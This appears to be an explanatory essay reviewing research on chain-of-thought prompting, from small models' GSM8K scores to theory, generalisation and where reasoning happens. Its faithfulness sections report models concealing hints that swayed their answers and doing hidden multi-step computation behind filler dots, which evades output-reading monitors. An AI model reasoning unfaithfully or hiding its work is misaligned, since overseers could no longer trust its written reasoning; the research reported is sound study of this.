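Fine-tuning on this set raised the score of Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3B parameters, from 44.6% to 68.2% without a verifier. A model with 125M parameters reached 63.1%, so making the model ten times larger added only 5 points. With a verifier choosing among 48 attempts, the 1.3B model scored 81.5%, higher than GPT-3.5 itself, which scored 77.4%.

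The task was easier for these models than for PaLM in one respect, because a Python interpreter did their arithmetic. They had also trained on millions of problems modelled on GSM8K. The result shows that a small model has enough capacity to solve most of these problems, but it does not refute Wei and colleagues' claim, which concerns prompting a general model.

Small general models can now solve GSM8K problems with chain-of-thought prompting. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives GSM8K scores for several small base models, which were pre-trained but not then trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained four examples with chains of thought.

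| Base model | Parameters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 59.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 75.4% |

Qwen3-0.6B beat PaLM 540B's 56.9% with one nine-hundredth of the parameters. It can write chains that usually lead to the right answer, which no model far below 10 billion parameters could do in 2022. The table does not show how much the chains contributed, because the Qwen team did not report scores for standard prompting.

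Google's Gemma 3 1B is larger than Qwen3-0.6B but solved almost none of the problems, so the difference must come mainly from training. The Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, some fourteen times the size of LaMDA's training text. This included synthetic textbooks and questions with answers, and a model specialised in mathematics generated some of the synthetic text. One stage of pre-training, lasting about 5 trillion tokens, increased the share of science, coding and reasoning text.

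Leaked test questions may also have raised Qwen3-0.6B's score, but they probably don't account for all of it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison of small models on original and altered GSM8K problems, and the largest drop it found was about 20 points. A drop of that size would leave Qwen3-0.6B near 40%.

Size still matters when the training is similar. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives base-model scores of 38.4% at 4B, 71.0% at 12B and 82.6% at 27B, and the Qwen team's figure for the 1B model is 2.2%. As with PaLM, the smallest model scores near zero and the larger ones do much better, but the improvement appears at a small fraction of PaLM's size. Google's further training after pre-training raises the scores to 35.9% at 1B and 84.0% at 4B, according to *T5Gemma 2* (2025). The 270M version with further training still scores only 1.9%,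 although the 125M model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on school maths reached 63.1%.

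## Whether the written steps are reasoning

Wei and colleagues put the word "reasoning" in their paper's title, but they wrote in the discussion that although a chain of thought imitates the way a person works through a problem, this leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning. Later researchers have turned the question into narrower, testable ones: whether the answer depends on the written steps, whether the steps have to make sense, and whether the skill extends to unfamiliar problems.

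### Why writing steps helps a network of fixed depth

PaLM, GPT-3 and LaMDA are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. The calculations within a layer run in parallel, so a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. In the kennel problem, the weekly total depends on the daily total, which depends on the amount each breed eats. A model that answers immediately has to fit this whole sequence into its layers. If it writes down the daily total first, it can read that number back in at the first layer and continue from there.

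Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this argument precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many calculations it can do one after another. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can. The team also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining a long series of permutations. Shallow networks failed when they had to answer directly but succeeded when they wrote out the steps.

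Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference the number of steps makes. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens before answering a question of length *n*. Let TIME(*t*(*n*)) be the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the upper limit, they proved that

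TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup>)

A transformer gains little if the number of tokens it writes before answering grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a slightly idealised transformer can simulate any machine with a finite number of states, which complexity theorists believe a transformer cannot do when it answers directly.

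These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, as questions grow without limit. GSM8K problems take at most eight steps, so the theorems do not prove that a network as deep as PaLM has to write anything down to solve them. They also do not show that training would find the right parameters. They do show that written steps can help compute an answer, rather than only comment on one the model has already reached.

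### Influences that models leave out

Most evidence that chains of thought can mislead comes from experiments with planted hints. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased their prompts, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. According to a summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the biases changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the biases in their chains of thought. Researchers call such a chain unfaithful, meaning that the written steps do not reflect what produced the answer.

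Reasoning models also fail to acknowledge some hints that influence their answers. Young reports that Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Small differences between models mean little, because three methods of classifying the same responses produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

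Which text a researcher reads also matters, because a reasoning model usually writes a long thinking text followed by a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither text.

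Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that reverse a comparison, so that answering "no" to both is a contradiction. One pair concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the question was whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When the question was whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, but with the explanation that "south of" means little for places so far apart.

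By the team's criteria, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to think briefly, was unfaithful on two, or 0.04%. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may instead be that rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls. They think this is unlikely to explain everything, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside a model before it began to write.

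Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They tested three models with 3B to 8B parameters, and the usual hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains as unfaithful. Yet when they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so some of the chains had influenced the answer.

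They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting. This supports their distinction for some hints, but it does not help a reader with only one chain tell whether it leaves anything out.

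### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

A more direct test is to change a written step and see what happens to the answer. On ordinary questions the result is hard to interpret, because nobody knows exactly what should follow from the change. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoided this problem with an artificial task in which four boxes hold the letters A to D. The model tracks the letters through a series of swaps and writes out the full order after each one.

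Suppose boxes 1 to 4 contain the letters A, B, C, D in that order, and the first instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2. The correct order is then B, A, C, D, but Xin changes it to C, A, B, D in the model's solution. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written step continues with C, A, D, B, while one that has tracked the letters independently continues with B, A, D, C.

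Xin tested 25 models. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed the altered step to its final answer 16% to 18% of the time at 0.6B parameters and 97% to 100% of the time at 14B. Google's Gemma 3 rose from 27% at 1B to 98% at 12B. Part of the increase reflects skill at the task, since a model must be able to track the boxes to carry an altered order forward. On problems where its own steps had been correct up to that point, the smallest Qwen3 followed the change 39% to 44% of the time, still far below the largest. Without written steps, even the 14B model did no better than guessing when there were four or more swaps.

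This is strong evidence that the answers depend on the steps, but it also exposes a weakness in the models. A careful person might notice that the altered order does not follow from the instruction, but the models returned to the correct order in at most 6% of cases.

Xin's results are compatible with the hint experiments because the two measure different things. Suppose a professor's suggestion leads a model to write an argument for option C and then choose C because of that argument. The answer depends on the written steps, even though they don't mention the suggestion. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that part of a hint's effect passed through the chain of thought even when the chain did not mention the hint.

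How much a model depends on its written steps also varies with the task. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often depended less on their chains, as Xin recounts. A large model can answer many ordinary questions without writing out steps, so changing the steps may not change its answer. Xin chose a task that the models could not do without writing out steps. GSM8K was close to such a task for PaLM 540B, which solved few of the problems when it answered directly.

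### Invalid exemplars and meaningless dots

If chain-of-thought prompting taught a model how to reason, exemplars with bad reasoning should ruin its accuracy. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. They rewrote the solutions in Wei and colleagues' exemplars so that the steps no longer led logically to the answer.

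In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39. The team also tried exemplars with the parts of each solution in random order, and exemplars with steps unrelated to the question.

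| Exemplars | GSM8K solve rate |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Prompts with invalid steps gave nearly three-quarters of the improvement that prompts with valid steps gave over answers alone. The remaining difference is probably real, since the prompt with valid steps led to the right answer in 134 of the 196 problems where only one of the two prompts did. Later models seem to depend even less on the logic of the exemplars. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), ChatGPT scored 79.2% and GPT-4 scored 89.5% on GSM8K when prompted with invalid exemplars, about the same as with valid ones.

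When text-davinci-002 reached the right answer after seeing invalid exemplars, its own steps were almost always sound. Wang, Min and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to solve such problems during its earlier training, and that the exemplars mainly showed it what form the answer should take. Kojima and colleagues' success with "Let's think step by step" supports this conclusion. These findings are evidence against the idea that eight examples taught PaLM to reason, but they don't settle whether PaLM could already reason.

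Other researchers have replaced the model's steps with meaningless text. In the 2022 test, PaLM did no better with a row of dots than with standard prompting. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots with suitable training. They trained a 34M-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and carries are ignored. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits, and 10 counts as 0 when the carry is ignored.

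The model solved these problems perfectly with dots before the answer, while a model that answered at once did poorly. The network can use each dot to add one pair of items, then check in the next layer whether a third item completes the sum. It can add all the pairs at the same time, so it does not need to write down one result before starting on the next. Dots do not let a transformer do the long serial calculations that written steps allow. The model needed training on solutions that split the problem into independent parts, and it did not learn to use dots from ordinary chains of thought.

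PaLM's failure with dots is consistent with Pfau and colleagues' success, because PaLM had not been trained to use them and the arithmetic in a GSM8K problem usually has to be done in order. The two results suggest that extra computation alone did not produce PaLM's score, although a longer row of dots remains untested.

Some newer models benefit from dots without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as what 93 plus Mozart's age at death is. Dots or other filler before the answer raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. The team could often read the intermediate values, such as Mozart's age at death, from the network's internal state at the dots. Copying that state from one problem into another pushed the model towards the first problem's answer.

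The same model worked differently when it wrote its steps out. Each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. With dots, its internal calculations resembled those it performs when answering directly, but were spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues show that a current model can do some multi-step work without showing it in its output, which is a problem for monitoring that relies on reading the output. They do not show that written steps are interchangeable with dots.

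### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A model could also get a high score by remembering problems like those in the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) checked for this with GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several model families did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, but the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both.

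GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the logic of GSM8K problems but changes details such as names and numbers. According to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), such changes lowered accuracy by 10% to 20%. Changing a name from Leah to Sophie should not affect a model that has fully grasped the method. Changing the numbers is a less clean test because it can make the arithmetic harder.

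Zhao and colleagues (2025) drew the harsher conclusion that chains of thought work only on problems similar to those in training. They trained small models from scratch on artificial letter puzzles so that they could control everything the models saw. When a test called for transformations absent from the training data, the share of exactly correct outputs fell to 0%, as Hobor and colleagues report. But a model trained only on a few letter puzzles has very little to generalise from, so the result may not carry over to models trained on a large part of the internet.

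Wei and colleagues ran a milder test of this kind in 2022. Their exemplars showed how to join the last letters of a two-word name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya", and they then tested the models on names of three and four words. Standard prompting failed on the longer names. With chain-of-thought prompting, the larger models solved some of them, though fewer than with two-word names. Recent models can extend a pattern much further. Xin's exemplars contained at most four swaps, yet the fully trained 14B version of Qwen3 correctly answered 99.7% of problems with 24 swaps.

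*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how familiar steps can solve an unfamiliar problem. For example, a model that has learned only to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add could solve 7 × 26 without having seen it before, by calculating 7 × 2 = 14, then 14 × 10 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. However, a wrong answer to one step can change the later questions. Depending on how sensitive the later steps are, the resulting error may stay within limits, grow steadily or grow exponentially.

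On this account, Zhao and colleagues may be right that each step has to resemble the training data, but the whole problem can still be new. How much this counts as reasoning depends partly on how people reason. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday situations. People averaged 71%, and small changes that should not have mattered affected both groups in similar ways. For example, most people know that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but many answer incorrectly when the soup is on the table, where it gets colder.

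People were also better at judging direction when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby painting. Carelessness does not seem to explain the errors, because a second group often repeated its mistakes when it saw the same questions again. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the human average, but some weaker models made errors more like people's.

Studdiford and Lupyan also altered the activity of individual neurons in the models. Neurons that responded to the specific content of a question did more to produce humanlike answers than neurons that responded to its abstract structure. The researchers could not run this experiment on people, so their claim that people also rely heavily on pattern matching rests on behavioural evidence. Still, if errors caused by a change of wording proved that a model does not reason, they would also prove that much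 of human thought is not reasoning.

### Where the reasoning might be

Researchers who accept that models reason still disagree about where the reasoning happens. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) compares three possibilities: that reasoning takes place mainly in the written steps, that the gains come simply from extra computation of any kind, or that reasoning takes place mainly in the network's hidden states and the text shows only part of it.

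Wenshuo Wang favours the working assumption that reasoning happens in a model's hidden states. In some experiments, researchers could tell from the model's internal state whether its answer would be correct before the model had written the relevant steps. In others, they improved its accuracy by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a chain of thought. Extra computation alone does not explain why those particular features matter. But Wang acknowledges that many of these experiments did not hold the amount of computation constant, and the written steps may matter more on tasks that force a model to use them.

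In Xin's box-swapping task, changing a written step changes the answer without making the text longer. Wenshuo Wang asks for this kind of evidence from anyone who claims that the reasoning is in the written steps. The model still needs its hidden states to work out each swap, but it passes the result to the next step through the text. For problems like this, the reasoning takes place in both the text and the network.

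*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a more philosophical argument, that imitating the step-by-step process people use is a kind of reasoning because it can produce new information. This definition would include PaLM's correct solutions. A stricter definition that also requires abstract rules that work regardless of content, or an accurate account of one's own motives, would exclude many of them, along with some human reasoning. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "reasoning" means, which further experiments on GSM8K will not settle.

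The strongest evidence that AI can solve problems beyond its training data now comes from research mathematics, where AI systems solved well-known open problems in 2026. The models could not have memorised solutions to these problems, because none existed.

Current systems can therefore find long, correct arguments that nobody had found before, and it is hard to call that mere recall. But a proof can be valid however its author arrived at it, so its validity does not show whether the text a system writes along the way is a faithful record of how it found the proof. These results also do not show what PaLM was doing in 2022, since it was a different model with different training. The evidence about PaLM comes from Wei and colleagues' ablations, which compared average scores under different prompts. Wei and colleagues did not alter individual steps in PaLM's own solutions, as Xin later did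 with other models, so their results cannot show how often an answer followed from the steps above it.
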